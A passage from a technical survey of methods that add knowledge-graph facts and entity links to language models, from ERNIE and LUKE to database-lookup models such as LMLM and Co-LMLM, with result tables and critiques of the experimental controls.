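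Suppose the text is "New York City" and the triples contain both "New York" and "New York City". Suppose also that the model generates the three words from its vocabulary with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, and copies "New York" with a probability of 0.02 and "New York City" with 0.1. Then $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.01$. The model can reach the second token by generating "York" after "New" or by copying "New York", so $\alpha_2 = 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.025$. It can complete the phrase by generating "City" or by copying all three words, so $\alpha_3 = 0.025 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.105$. The program needs only one pass through the text, however many combinations there are.

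The same totals give the probability of each reading. Copying the full name accounts for 0.1 of the 0.105, or 95%. Hayashi and colleagues applied this to an article about Madonna's song "Sorry". For the phrase "by American singer Madonna", the model assigned 97% to the relation "performer". For "written and produced by Madonna", it assigned 77% to "lyrics by" and 15% to "performer". Distant supervision would attach both relations to both mentions. The model had learned to distinguish them without labels showing which was right. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how often its choices were correct.

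Copying whole names also produced cleaner text. The NKLM, which copies word by word, often stopped halfway through a name or switched to another. In samples the researchers checked, 18% of its complete mentions didn't fit the sentence, compared with 11% for the new model.

### Smaller gains on longer articles

Hayashi and colleagues tested their model with an LSTM and with Transformer-XL, an early example of the transformer networks used in today's language models. They used the film-actor articles and a linked version of WikiText-103, which has 27,685 training articles. They used the WikiText-103 articles once in full and once with only the opening sections.

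| Network and text | Plain network | NKLM | Latent relation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, actors | 208.4 | 87.9 | 82.9 |
| LSTM, openings | 86.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| LSTM, full articles | 49.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |
| Transformer-XL, actors | 162.7 | 92.9 | 76.5 |
| Transformer-XL, openings | 53.0 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Transformer-XL, full articles | 33.0 | 35.3 | 32.2 |

The latent relation model had the lowest perplexity in every row, although its lead over the NKLM on openings with an LSTM was not statistically significant. Its advantage over the plain network shrank with stronger networks and longer texts. On openings, it reduced perplexity by 36% with the LSTM and 15% with Transformer-XL. On full articles, the reductions were 8% and 2%.

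An article's opening mostly states basic facts about its topic, which are the facts that a graph contains. Later, the article describes a battle, a plot or a recording session, and the topic's triples are of little use. The need for a supplied topic is another limitation, since a news report or a forum thread may have no single subject. KGLM does not need a supplied topic, but evaluating it takes far more computation, and *Barack's Wife Hillary* names the model's reliance on annotated tokens as a weakness.

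Nobody tested KGLM at a larger scale in these papers, but Liu, Yogatama and Blunsom (2022), in *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models*, tried a related approach on WikiText-103. They criticised the earlier models' complicated rules for linking text to a graph. Their model, RelationLM, finds up to 300 triples about prominent entities in the preceding text, computes a weighted average of their vectors, and mixes this average into the hidden state before predicting each word. Because the model makes no hidden choice of a single fact, there is no sum over annotations to estimate.

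Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 19.0 on the development articles with or without triples from Freebase. Liu and colleagues noticed that many of these triples came from Wikipedia's infoboxes and covered things like occupation, birthplace and religion, which they considered too general to help in most contexts. When they instead used triples that a program had extracted from the training articles, perplexity fell to 18.5. The number of triples per entity was similar in both cases, so the improvement probably came from the content of the triples.

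On the test articles, the extracted triples reduced perplexity from 19.9 to 19.2. SPALM, a model that looks up similar passages of training text and the words that followed them, reached 19.0 without triples, and combining the two methods gave 18.6.

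## Do links improve an ordinary pretrained model?

KGLM, which selects a fact before generating a word, required a special network and an evaluation method that took a lot of computation. From 2019 on, many researchers instead kept a standard transformer and added entity links to its inputs, training objective or training text. The resulting models usually performed better than the plain models they started from. However, some of the gains came from extra training, and a later study found that random entities often worked as well as the correct ones.

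Most of these researchers started from BERT, which Google released in 2018, or from its successor RoBERTa. During training, a program hides about 15% of the tokens in a passage, and BERT predicts them from the words on both sides. Researchers then fine-tune it, or train it a little further on labelled examples of one task. Generative models, which write text from left to right, have since overtaken BERT, so its scores are out of date. The experiments are still useful because these models were small enough to train both with and without links.

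### Graph vectors beside the words

Bob Dylan "wrote" both *Blowin' in the Wind* and *Chronicles: Volume One*. A model that doesn't recognise the titles can't tell that he composed a song and authored a book. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, supplied this kind of information as vectors from Wikidata. (Their model, from Tsinghua University, has the same name as an unrelated one from Baidu.)

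They first ran TransE, the method behind KGLM's entity vectors, on 24 million triples to get a vector for each of five million entities. They then aligned English Wikipedia with these entities. ERNIE's first six layers process only words. In each of the next six, a fusion step combines the vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ of a mention's first token with the vector $\mathbf{e}_k$ of the linked entity:

$$\mathbf{h}_j = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_t \mathbf{w}_j + \mathbf{W}_e \mathbf{e}_k + \mathbf{b})$$

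Here $\mathbf{W}_t$, $\mathbf{W}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The layer computes new token and entity vectors from $\mathbf{h}_j$. For a token without a link, it leaves out the entity term.

The links also supervise an extra training task. In 15% of cases, the program hides the entity linked to a mention, and ERNIE has to pick it from the entities in the passage. In another 5%, the program substitutes a random entity to train ERNIE to handle linking errors. ERNIE still needs links after training, so Zhang and colleagues ran an entity linker, TAGME, on their test sentences.

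On FewRel, a test of choosing the relation between two entities from 80 options, ERNIE had an F1 of 88.3 and BERT 84.9. ERNIE scored 85.8 without entity vectors during fine-tuning, so most of its gain over BERT depended on having links when using the model. The comparison isn't fully matched because BERT lacked ERNIE's additional training on Wikipedia. On GLUE, a collection of general language tests, the two were about equal.

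In *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019) built an entity linker into BERT. Their model, KnowBert, retrieves vectors for relevant entities and uses attention to update the word vectors with them. They report that KnowBert recalls facts and extracts relations better than BERT, at a similar speed.

### A memory for each entity

The words "Charles" and "Darwin" also occur in the names of a river and a city, so an ordinary transformer has to work out from context that together they mean the naturalist. Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020), in *Entities as Experts*, gave each of one million entities its own vector, which the model learns from text rather than from a graph. These vectors form a memory between the fourth and fifth of the model's 12 layers. For each mention $m$, the model turns the vectors of its first and last tokens into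 a query $\mathbf{h}_m$, compares this with every entity vector $\mathbf{e}_j$, and adds a weighted average to the text:

$$\alpha_j = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}_m), \qquad \mathbf{E}_m = \sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{e}_j$$

Wikipedia's hyperlinks supervise the weights. If "Darwin" links to the naturalist's article, training raises the weight $\alpha_j$ of his vector. Only about 12% of the 140 million mentions have a hyperlink, and the model gets no guidance on what to retrieve for the rest. The model also learns to detect mentions, so users don't have to supply links.

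Févry and colleagues compared three versions with almost the same number of weights. One had no memory and used the links only to train entity prediction at the final layer. Another had the memory but no link supervision. The tests included LAMA, fill-in-the-blank statements that probe which facts a model can recall, and TriviaQA, quiz questions the models had to answer without documents.

| Percentage correct | Links at the final layer, no memory | Memory, no links | Memory with links |
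|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens in linked mentions | 45.0 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| LAMA, facts from T-REx | 31.8 | 30.0 | 37.4 |
| LAMA, average of all parts | 17.4 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.7 | not reported | 43.2 |

A smaller model with neither links nor memory also predicted 45.0% of the hidden tokens, so link supervision at the final layer alone did not help with this task. Memory alone helped only slightly, but links and memory together added about 12 points. This is good evidence that links can teach a transformer something it would not learn from the same text alone. The benefit was mostly limited to facts about entities, and scores on LAMA's questions about everyday concepts hardly changed.

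The researchers also replaced the learned vectors with TransE vectors like ERNIE's, using a smaller set of 200,000 entities. The TriviaQA score was 24.2 with fixed TransE vectors, compared with 30.9 for vectors learned from a random start. Letting the TransE vectors change during training raised the score to 30.6, no better than the random start. For quiz questions, at least, the benefit seems to have come from the links in the text rather than the graph's triples.

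Linking errors led to wrong answers. When asked which early aviator flew a plane named Jason, the model linked "Jason" to the Greek hero and answered "Icarus". It also did much worse on answers that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text, so rare entities gained least from the links.

T5, a Google model with 30 times as many weights as the entity memory model, scored 42.3 on TriviaQA, just below the smaller model's 43.2. Extra training on filling in missing phrases, mostly names and dates, raised T5's score to 53.3. This training requires a program to find the names, but not to link them to anything.

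### Entities as tokens

*LUKE* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2020) adds entities to the input sequence as separate tokens. For "Beyoncé lives in Los Angeles", the model receives the words plus one token for the singer and one for the city. Its attention mechanism uses different learned matrices for word-to-word, word-to-entity, entity-to-word and entity-to-entity attention.

LUKE starts from RoBERTa and is trained further on Wikipedia. During this training, 15% of the entity tokens are hidden, and LUKE has to identify each one from a list of 500,000 entities, with hyperlinks supplying the right answers. For most tasks after training, LUKE receives only blank entity tokens that mark where a name is, so it doesn't need links. The exception is the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, for which researchers used a list of names and the entities they usually refer to.

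Yamada and colleagues also gave RoBERTa 200,000 extra training steps on the same text, as many as LUKE had received. Its F1 on CoNLL-2003, a test of finding and classifying names, rose only from 92.4 to 92.5, while LUKE scored 94.3. On SQuAD, RoBERTa with extra training scored 94.7, close to LUKE's 95.0.

Extra training therefore doesn't explain LUKE's lead on names, but a better input format might. Without entity tokens in its input, LUKE scored 92.9 on CoNLL-2003, close to RoBERTa's score. Most of the gain depends on having one token that stands for a whole name. The experiment doesn't measure how much training this token on hyperlinks contributed. Testing that would require a version of LUKE trained with the same tokens but without the correct entities.

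### Spotting the wrong name

Xiong, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Pretrained Encyclopedia*, used links to create errors for a model to detect. A program replaces some of the entities in Wikipedia with others of the same type, so that a sentence might name Sega instead of Nintendo as a game's publisher. The altered sentence is still grammatical, and the model has to judge from the context $C$ whether each name $e$ is the original. Training maximises

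$$J = \begin{cases} \log P(e \mid C) & \text{if the name is original} \\ \log\,(1 - P(e \mid C)) & \text{if the program replaced it} \end{cases}$$

The links identify the mentions, and Wikidata's "instance of" relation supplies replacements of the right type. The finished model has the same structure as BERT and works without links.

The swapped-entity model had received a million extra training updates, so Xiong and colleagues also trained BERT for another million updates on Wikipedia without swapping any names.

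| Test | BERT | BERT with extra training | Swapped-entity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, F1 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| Quasar-T (quiz questions), F1 | 46.1 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| SQuAD, exact answers | 83.4 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| FIGER (types of entity), accuracy | 54.5 | 54.2 | 60.2 |

Extra training accounts for nearly all of the gain on TriviaQA, more than half of the gain on Quasar-T, and none of the gain on FIGER, where a model must assign detailed types to an entity from a short context. In the three question-answering tests, the models could read passages containing the answer, so these scores are weak evidence of which facts they had memorised.

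The researchers tested memory more directly by having models rank possible answers to statements such as "the capital of France is". For ten relations, the swapped-entity model placed a correct answer among its top ten 28.9% of the time on average, compared with 16.3% for GPT-2 and 11.3% for a BERT of the same size. The result is less impressive than it looks because the test closely resembles the model's training task of telling the right name from others of the same type, and the comparison leaves out the BERT with extra training.

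### Random entities instead of the right ones

If a model improves because it uses facts about the linked entities, it should do worse when given facts about the wrong entities. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* on ERNIE, KnowBert, LUKE, K-BERT and KeBioLM. K-BERT inserts triples into the sentence as text, and KeBioLM adds vectors from a biomedical graph.

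They fine-tuned and tested each model with correctly matched knowledge, and again with entities or triples drawn at random from the same source. They kept the other settings the same and ran every experiment with five random seeds. The table gives some of the results, with standard deviations after the ± sign. They did not rerun the plain models, so the baselines are scores from earlier papers.

| Model and test | Plain baseline | Correct knowledge | Random knowledge |
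|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity (entity types) | 73.56 | 75.33 ± 0.41 | 75.37 ± 0.31 |
| ERNIE, TACRED (relations) | 66.00 | 63.79 ± 3.60 | 63.73 ± 3.64 |
| ERNIE, FewRel (relations) | 84.89 | 87.87 ± 0.33 | 85.62 ± 0.26 |
| LUKE, SQuAD | 90.9 | 92.34 ± 0.09 | 92.39 ± 0.11 |
| KnowBert, WiC (word senses) | not given | 69.53 ± 1.24 | 69.25 ± 1.09 |
| K-BERT, medical names | 92.5 | 94.00 ± 0.18 | 93.89 ± 0.33 |
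| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 ± 1.05 | 88.57 ± 0.92 |

Except on FewRel, whether the knowledge was correct made almost no difference. The models did about as well with Gaussian noise in place of entity vectors, with ERNIE scoring 75.07 on Open Entity and LUKE 92.33 on SQuAD. (For these two models, the noise comparison mistakenly lists the main results' correct-knowledge figures as "random", but the scores are so close that this hardly matters.) When the researchers replaced the correct entities in a trained ERNIE's test input with random ones, more than 99.6% of its predictions on TACRED stayed the same.

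Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the added vectors work as data augmentation, introducing small disturbances that keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely. In one experiment with ERNIE, correct entities, random entities and noise all narrowed the gap between training loss and held-out loss.

They also suspected that large graphs supply too much irrelevant detail. When they appended triples to the input of a plain BERT, the advantage of correct triples over random ones tended to shrink as they added more triples. They then tried one short description per entity, such as "Grumpy Cat cat animal". On FewRel, correct descriptions scored 87.34 and random ones 83.43. On Open Entity, the difference was only 0.38. In a trial with ChatGPT, the model gave 46 correct answers out of 50 with the descriptions and 44 without, a difference too small to mean much.

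### Which gains survive

ERNIE's gain on FewRel depends on having the correct entities. ERNIE scored 2.25 points higher with them than with random entities used as a control, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Its score with random entities was about the same as its score without entity vectors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Fu and colleagues distrust this result because FewRel's labels are Wikidata relations. In TransE, the difference between two entities' vectors approximates their relation, so the vectors could reveal the answer. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues had removed FewRel's facts from the graph before training, which rules out the simplest kind of leak. The vectors might still place Dylan near other musicians and *Blowin' in the Wind* near other songs, making "composer" a likely guess. But that is legitimate background knowledge, which the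 links were meant to supply.

ERNIE's gain on Open Entity also remains, but correct links at the time of use can't be the reason, because ERNIE still beat BERT by 1.8 points with random entities. The noise may have helped, as Fu and colleagues propose. But every version of ERNIE in their experiment had already trained on correctly linked Wikipedia text, and the links or the additional text itself may have improved its word vectors. Adding noise to a plain BERT and pretraining ERNIE on shuffled links would help separate these explanations.

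The TACRED result is not informative, because ERNIE scored below the published BERT baseline with either kind of entity and varied widely between runs. The LUKE result is weak evidence. SQuAD is the only task on which Yamada and colleagues gave LUKE linked entities, and removing all entity tokens had lowered its F1 there by only 0.2 points, so there was almost no gain for random entities to remove. Also, the baseline in the table is BERT, whereas LUKE starts from the stronger RoBERTa.

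Fu and colleagues changed the knowledge only during fine-tuning and testing, and they acknowledge that similar methods have had some success in pretraining. Their control therefore does not apply to swapped-entity training, which uses no links after pretraining. They also did not test Entities as Experts, whose score fell from 56.9% to 46.9% when its memory lost link supervision. That drop is hard to attribute to noise because the text and model size stayed the same. Shuffling the hyperlinks during pretraining would be a stricter test.

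The control shows that we can't conclude a model uses a graph's facts just because it scores higher with the graph than without it.

### Facts written out as sentences

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and turns the graph into text. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (Agarwal, Ge and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator called TEKGEN to convert about 45 million triples from the English Wikidata into a corpus of 18 million sentences called KELM.

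To get training examples for the generator, the researchers used distant supervision to match 16 million triples to 8 million sentences from the opening sections of the entities' Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned a version of T5 to produce each sentence from its triples.

Wikipedia sentences often contain more facts than the triples matched to them, so T5 learned to make up the rest. Given only the dates of birth and death of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, it described him as an "Albanian actor". T5 did this less often after a short second round of training on WebNLG, a small dataset in which sentences and triples match exactly.

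To make the sentences read naturally, the program grouped up to five triples about the same subject, choosing relations that often appear together in Wikipedia. For example, it combined three triples about *To Kill a Mockingbird* into one sentence on Harper Lee's 1961 Pulitzer Prize. A filter based on BERT then removed the 1% of sentences that seemed least faithful to their triples. Human raters scored the output for 200 groups at an average of 4.36 out of 5 for meaning and 4.60 for fluency. A version trained only on WebNLG had scored 3.97 and 4.15.

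Agarwal and colleagues added KELM to the documents available to REALM, a Google model that searches a collection of text while it predicts hidden words or answers questions. They report that this improved results on question answering and LAMA, and that sentences worked better than raw triples. REALM could look up the KELM sentences while answering, so the result shows that they are useful to search but doesn't show whether a model without search would remember facts from them.

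Any language model can train on KELM without special layers or an entity linker. But KELM's sentences contain names rather than QIDs, so they are as ambiguous as any other plain text.

### True answers against likely ones

Researchers still add graph facts to the training of generative models. In *Position*, a review of how graphs can help language models, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite ERNIE, KnowBert and swapped-entity training as examples of adding these facts during pretraining. They note that pretraining is expensive and that adapting an existing model is a practical alternative.

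*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) continues training models that have been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. It uses questions made from Wikidata triples and doesn't add links to text.

They argue that models get rare facts wrong because common ones crowd them out. If a corpus states a thousand times that brand A's shoes are red and only once that brand B's are blue, a model can do well by predicting "red" after "shoes are" and ignoring the brand. In terms of triples, the model learns the probability of an object given the relation, $P(o \mid r)$, when it should learn $P(o \mid s, r)$, which also depends on the subject.

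To find the answers that crowd out the truth, the researchers had each model list its most probable answers to the questions. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct "Yungay Province" only 29th. For each type of question, they collected the most frequent answers and paired the true answer $o_w$ with false ones $o_l$ from this list. They then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For a question $x$, its loss is

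$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before this training, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function. Making the true answer ten times as likely reduces the loss exactly as much as making the false one ten times less likely. DPO can therefore succeed by its own measure without making the truth likely enough for the model to give it as an answer. PretrainRL adds the ordinary next-token loss on the true answer to prevent this.

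The table shows the percentage of PopQA questions that two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly. Many of these questions are about obscure entities.

| Training on the questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.05 | 16.32 |
| DPO only | 9.67 | 13.08 |
| Next-token loss only | 29.97 | 38.53 |
| PretrainRL (both) | 37.69 | 48.61 |

DPO alone made the models worse, but combining it with the next-token loss worked better than the next-token loss alone. However, Liu and colleagues trained the models on PopQA's questions and answers, repeated three times, and don't describe a separate test set. The scores therefore mainly measure how well the models memorised those answers, and don't show whether they became more reliable on other facts.

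Other abilities also declined somewhat. The smaller model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.80 to 66.07, although the researchers describe the overall decline as not noticeable. An ordinary fine-tuning run scored only 4.02.

PretrainRL's questions identify their subjects by name alone. PretrainRL kept only PopQA subjects with a single answer so that the training examples would not contradict each other. This probably also removed some of the ambiguous names that entity identifiers would have helped with most.

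## Can annotated text teach a model to look facts up?

Zhao and colleagues used annotated text to teach small models, called limited memory language models (LMLMs), to fetch facts from a database instead of memorising them. Most of the models described so far were meant to hold more knowledge about entities in their own weights or vectors. With these lookups, LMLMs answer far more questions correctly than plain models trained on the same text, though they still make wrong lookups. A successor, Co-LMLM, does better on most tests but often fails to make a lookup when it needs one.

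Since the annotations contain names instead of QIDs, the results are evidence for marking facts in training text, and only indirectly for linking entities.

### Napoleon's date of birth

In the annotated version of "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", a database query and its answer come right after "on". Four special tokens separate the parts. The table shows the whole sequence and which parts the model is trained to predict.

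| Part of the training text | Role | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | original text | yes |
| first marker | opens the lookup | yes |
| "Napoleon" | entity | yes |
| second marker | separates entity and relation | yes |
| "Birth Date" | relation | yes |
| third marker | requests the answer | yes |
| "August 15, 1769" | answer from the database | no |
| fourth marker | closes the lookup | no |
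| "August 15, 1769." | original text | yes |

No search takes place during training, because the annotator has already written the answer into the text. After training, the model generates the opening marker, the entity and the relation. Once it generates the third marker, a program searches the database and inserts the answer and the closing marker. The model then continues, normally by copying the date.

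### Skipping the answer

The training objective is ordinary next-token prediction with one change. Zhao and colleagues multiply the loss at each token by a mask $m_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the returned answer and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. The model is therefore not trained to predict "August 15, 1769" straight after the query, which it could do only by remembering the date. It is trained to predict the date in the original sentence, but by then the date appears a few tokens earlier in its input. Copying the date is much easier than memorising it, so training should do little to store it in the weights.

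In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues explain that they want the weights to keep general knowledge. A longer version of the sentence adds that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. A model can use the general knowledge that a person has a mother, a birthplace and a date of birth in many other sentences. The particular name, town and date are useful in very few, yet take up much of a model's memory.

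### Finding the closest entry

The LMLM writes its queries as free text, so they may not match the database exactly. It might write (Napoleon, Birthday) when the entry uses "Birth Date". A small separate model therefore turns the query and every entry into vectors, and the program returns the answer from the entry with the highest cosine similarity to the query, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the best entry scores below 0.6, the program returns the word "unknown", and the LMLM has not been trained in how to continue from there.

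The researchers also tried a stricter method that lets the model write only queries that exist in the database. With this method, 23.5% of the claims in biographies by their largest LMLM were correct, compared with 31.9% with fuzzy matching. They suggest the database is still too small for the stricter method.

However, the closest entry that fuzzy matching finds can be about something else. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the database for the manager under whom he had become a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono". The plain model did worse, describing Ko Itakura as an album by the singer Koda Kumi.

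### Three kinds of perplexity

An LMLM's perplexity is difficult to compare with a plain model's because the annotated text contains extra tokens that the plain model never has to predict, and because the LMLM gets some of the answers from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated perplexity in three ways, always dividing by the number of tokens in the original text.

Static perplexity assumes perfect lookups. The test text already contains the right queries and answers, and only the original words count. Dynamic perplexity also counts only the original words, but the model writes its own queries and receives whatever the database returns. Both use the formula

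$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|T_{\text{org}}|}\sum_{t \in T_{\text{org}}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $T_{\text{org}}$ is the set of original tokens. Normalised perplexity goes back to perfect lookups but adds the loss on the queries to the sum, so it also measures how hard the queries are to predict.

Suppose a plain model gives Napoleon's date of birth a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is a loss of 6.9. An LMLM might give the whole query a probability of 0.1 and then, after the lookup returns the date, copy it with a probability of 0.9. Static perplexity would include only the copying loss of 0.1, while normalised perplexity would include the combined loss of 2.4 for the query and the copying. If the model's own query returned the wrong date, the loss in the dynamic version could be higher than the plain model's 6.9.

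On held-out Wikipedia text, the largest LMLM, with 382 million weights, had a static perplexity of 5.2, a normalised perplexity of 6.1 and a dynamic perplexity of 6.3, compared with 7.7 for the plain model. Lookups therefore helped even when the model wrote the queries itself, and predicting a query was on average easier than recalling the fact.

The dynamic figure still makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The researchers forced lookups where the annotator had put them, which signals to the model that a fact comes next. The figure also leaves out the loss on the queries, while the normalised figure includes that loss but assumes correct answers. None of the three figures accounts for both the difficulty of writing queries and the harm from wrong answers.

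### Twice the factual precision

The plain model had the same architecture as the LMLM and trained for eight passes over the same three billion tokens of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on three tests of factual accuracy.

FActScore measures accuracy in longer texts. Each model wrote biographies of 100 people, and a program split them into single claims and calculated the percentage that a trusted source supports. T-REx, here a test made from the dataset of the same name, has 11,615 statements with the last word missing. An answer counts as correct if it is among the model's first five words. For PopQA, the researchers used 1,399 questions about entities whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. The models had not been trained to answer questions, so GPT-4 added the beginning of an answer to each question, such as "Ufa is the capital of".

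| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same LMLM without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The LMLM came close to Llama 2, a model with about 18 times as many weights, on two tests and far surpassed it on PopQA. Its advantage is largest on PopQA because a database can store a fact that occurs once in the corpus as reliably as one that occurs a thousand times. On five simple tests of language understanding, the LMLM averaged 37.8 and the plain model 37.7, so the LMLM's accuracy did not measurably reduce its general language ability. But both models scored only about 7 points above random guessing (30.7), so these tests could have shown only a small loss.

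The improvement on T-REx is less certain than it looks. The 2025 version also reports that the first token was correct in 34.5% of cases for the plain model and 34.6% for the LMLM. The LMLM evidently gave the right answer more often, but not as its first word, perhaps because many database answers are lists, such as all of someone's occupations.

The researchers also influenced when the LMLM looked things up. On T-REx, they forced a lookup at the missing word, and for the biographies, they raised the probability of the lookup markers. These scores therefore mainly show how useful the lookups are once they happen.

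Both models were trained on the same text, but the added queries and answers make the LMLM's version longer. As a result, training the LMLM took 1.72 times as much computation, and generating each token took 2.21 times as long. A plain model trained with as much computation as the LMLM could have been larger, though Llama 2's PopQA score suggests that a modest increase in size would not have closed the gap on rare entities.

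### Turning the database off

If an LMLM relies on its database for facts, it should do worse than a plain model when the database is unavailable. Without the database, LMLMs of four sizes scored between 8.5 and 13.5 points below the corresponding plain models on T-REx. On FActScore, two of the four scored slightly higher than their plain counterparts and two scored lower.

Missing knowledge may not be the only reason for the drop on T-REx. In training, a lookup came before nearly every date and name, so the models had little practice writing one without a lookup. But a second experiment supports the researchers' explanation. They trained models on facts about invented authors and tracked how well the models could predict the database answers. Models trained with the ordinary loss soon learned the answers, while those trained with the masked loss hardly improved.

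Zhao and colleagues also tested whether every fact is worth looking up. They briefly trained an LMLM and a plain model, then compared their losses on the five tokens after each lookup. A large difference means the fact is hard to memorise. For example, the difference was 3.23 for the name of the astronomer Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor, Donald Menzel. It was only 0.003 for the location of Kagoshima District, Kagoshima, because the name already includes the prefecture.

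They then trained models that looked up only the hardest quarter of the facts, the hardest half, and so on. For the LMLM with 176 million weights, FActScore rose from 10.1 with no lookups to 17.2 with a quarter, 26.1 with half and 30.6 with all of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking up the harder half. Looking up the easy facts as well helped a little and did no measurable harm.

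The researchers inspected 50 examples from T-REx to see how lookups fail. In 64%, the query matched an entry exactly. In 18%, the incomplete statement gave too little context to tell what to look up, and in another 10%, the database had no entry for the fact. The rest involved ambiguous names or relations, or queries with several matching entries.

### A query without words

An LMLM has to compress each query into an entity and a relation. Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues introduced in July 2026, generates a single fact marker when it needs a fact, instead of writing out a query. It uses its hidden state at this marker, the vector that the network computes there, as the query.

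For example, the hidden state after "Napoleon was born on" depends on the whole text so far, including any clues to which Napoleon is meant. A program compares this vector with those in the database and inserts the text stored with the closest one if the similarity is at least 0.7. The model then continues as an LMLM would. Forming the query takes 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a version of the model that writes its query as a question.

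The model has to learn to produce useful vectors, and the questions in its annotated text serve this purpose. Each marked fact has a question, such as "When was Napoleon born?", followed by a marker of its own. Training compares the vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ at the $i$-th fact in the text with the vector $\mathbf{q}_i$ at the end of its question. In a batch of $B$ facts, the probability of picking the right question for a fact from all the questions in the batch is

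$$P(\mathbf{q}_i \mid \mathbf{f}_i) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{q}_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{q}_j/\tau}}$$

The probability of picking the right fact for a question, $P(\mathbf{f}_i \mid \mathbf{q}_i)$, works the same way in the other direction. The contrastive loss averages the negative logarithms of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{-\log P(\mathbf{q}_i \mid \mathbf{f}_i) - \log P(\mathbf{f}_i \mid \mathbf{q}_i)}{2}$$

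The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.07, amplifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has only two questions, and a fact's vector has a similarity of 0.8 with the right one and 0.6 with the wrong one. Dividing the difference by 0.07 gives 2.86, so the right question is $e^{2.86} \approx 17$ times as likely as the wrong one and has a probability of about 0.95.

The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is a next-token loss that skips the inserted facts, as in LMLM. This loss does include the opening fact marker, because the model has to learn when to look something up.

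After training, the researchers ran the model over the corpus once more and stored the vector at every fact marker with the words found there. The questions were needed only during training, to bring together the vectors of facts that answer the same question. The model can therefore match a new sentence about Napoleon's birth to an old one with different wording.

### Results at 360 million weights

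Feldman and colleagues trained Co-LMLM, a plain model, and a rebuilt LMLM on Wikipedia, using the same architecture and settings for all three. They added TriviaQA's quiz questions and SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult short-answer questions, many about obscure subjects. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025, *SimpleQA Verified*) selected these 1,000 questions from an earlier OpenAI test and corrected them.

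| Test | Plain model | Rebuilt LMLM | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FActScore | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM scored more than 20 points higher than the plain model on every test except T-REx, where the 1.1-point difference is about the size of the margin of error. Without its database, it lost nearly all of its advantage on the three question-answering tests, but its FActScore stayed well above the plain model's. FActScore is the percentage of a model's claims that are supported, so Co-LMLM may have kept its higher score by making safer claims.

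The rebuilt LMLM scored 26.6 on PopQA, much lower than the 50.8 that Zhao and colleagues reported for theirs. Differences in how the two teams worded the questions probably account for much of the gap. The earlier test gave the model the beginning of the answer, which leads naturally to a lookup, whereas Co-LMLM's published examples give it only the question. Part of Co-LMLM's lead over LMLM may therefore come from handling questions better.

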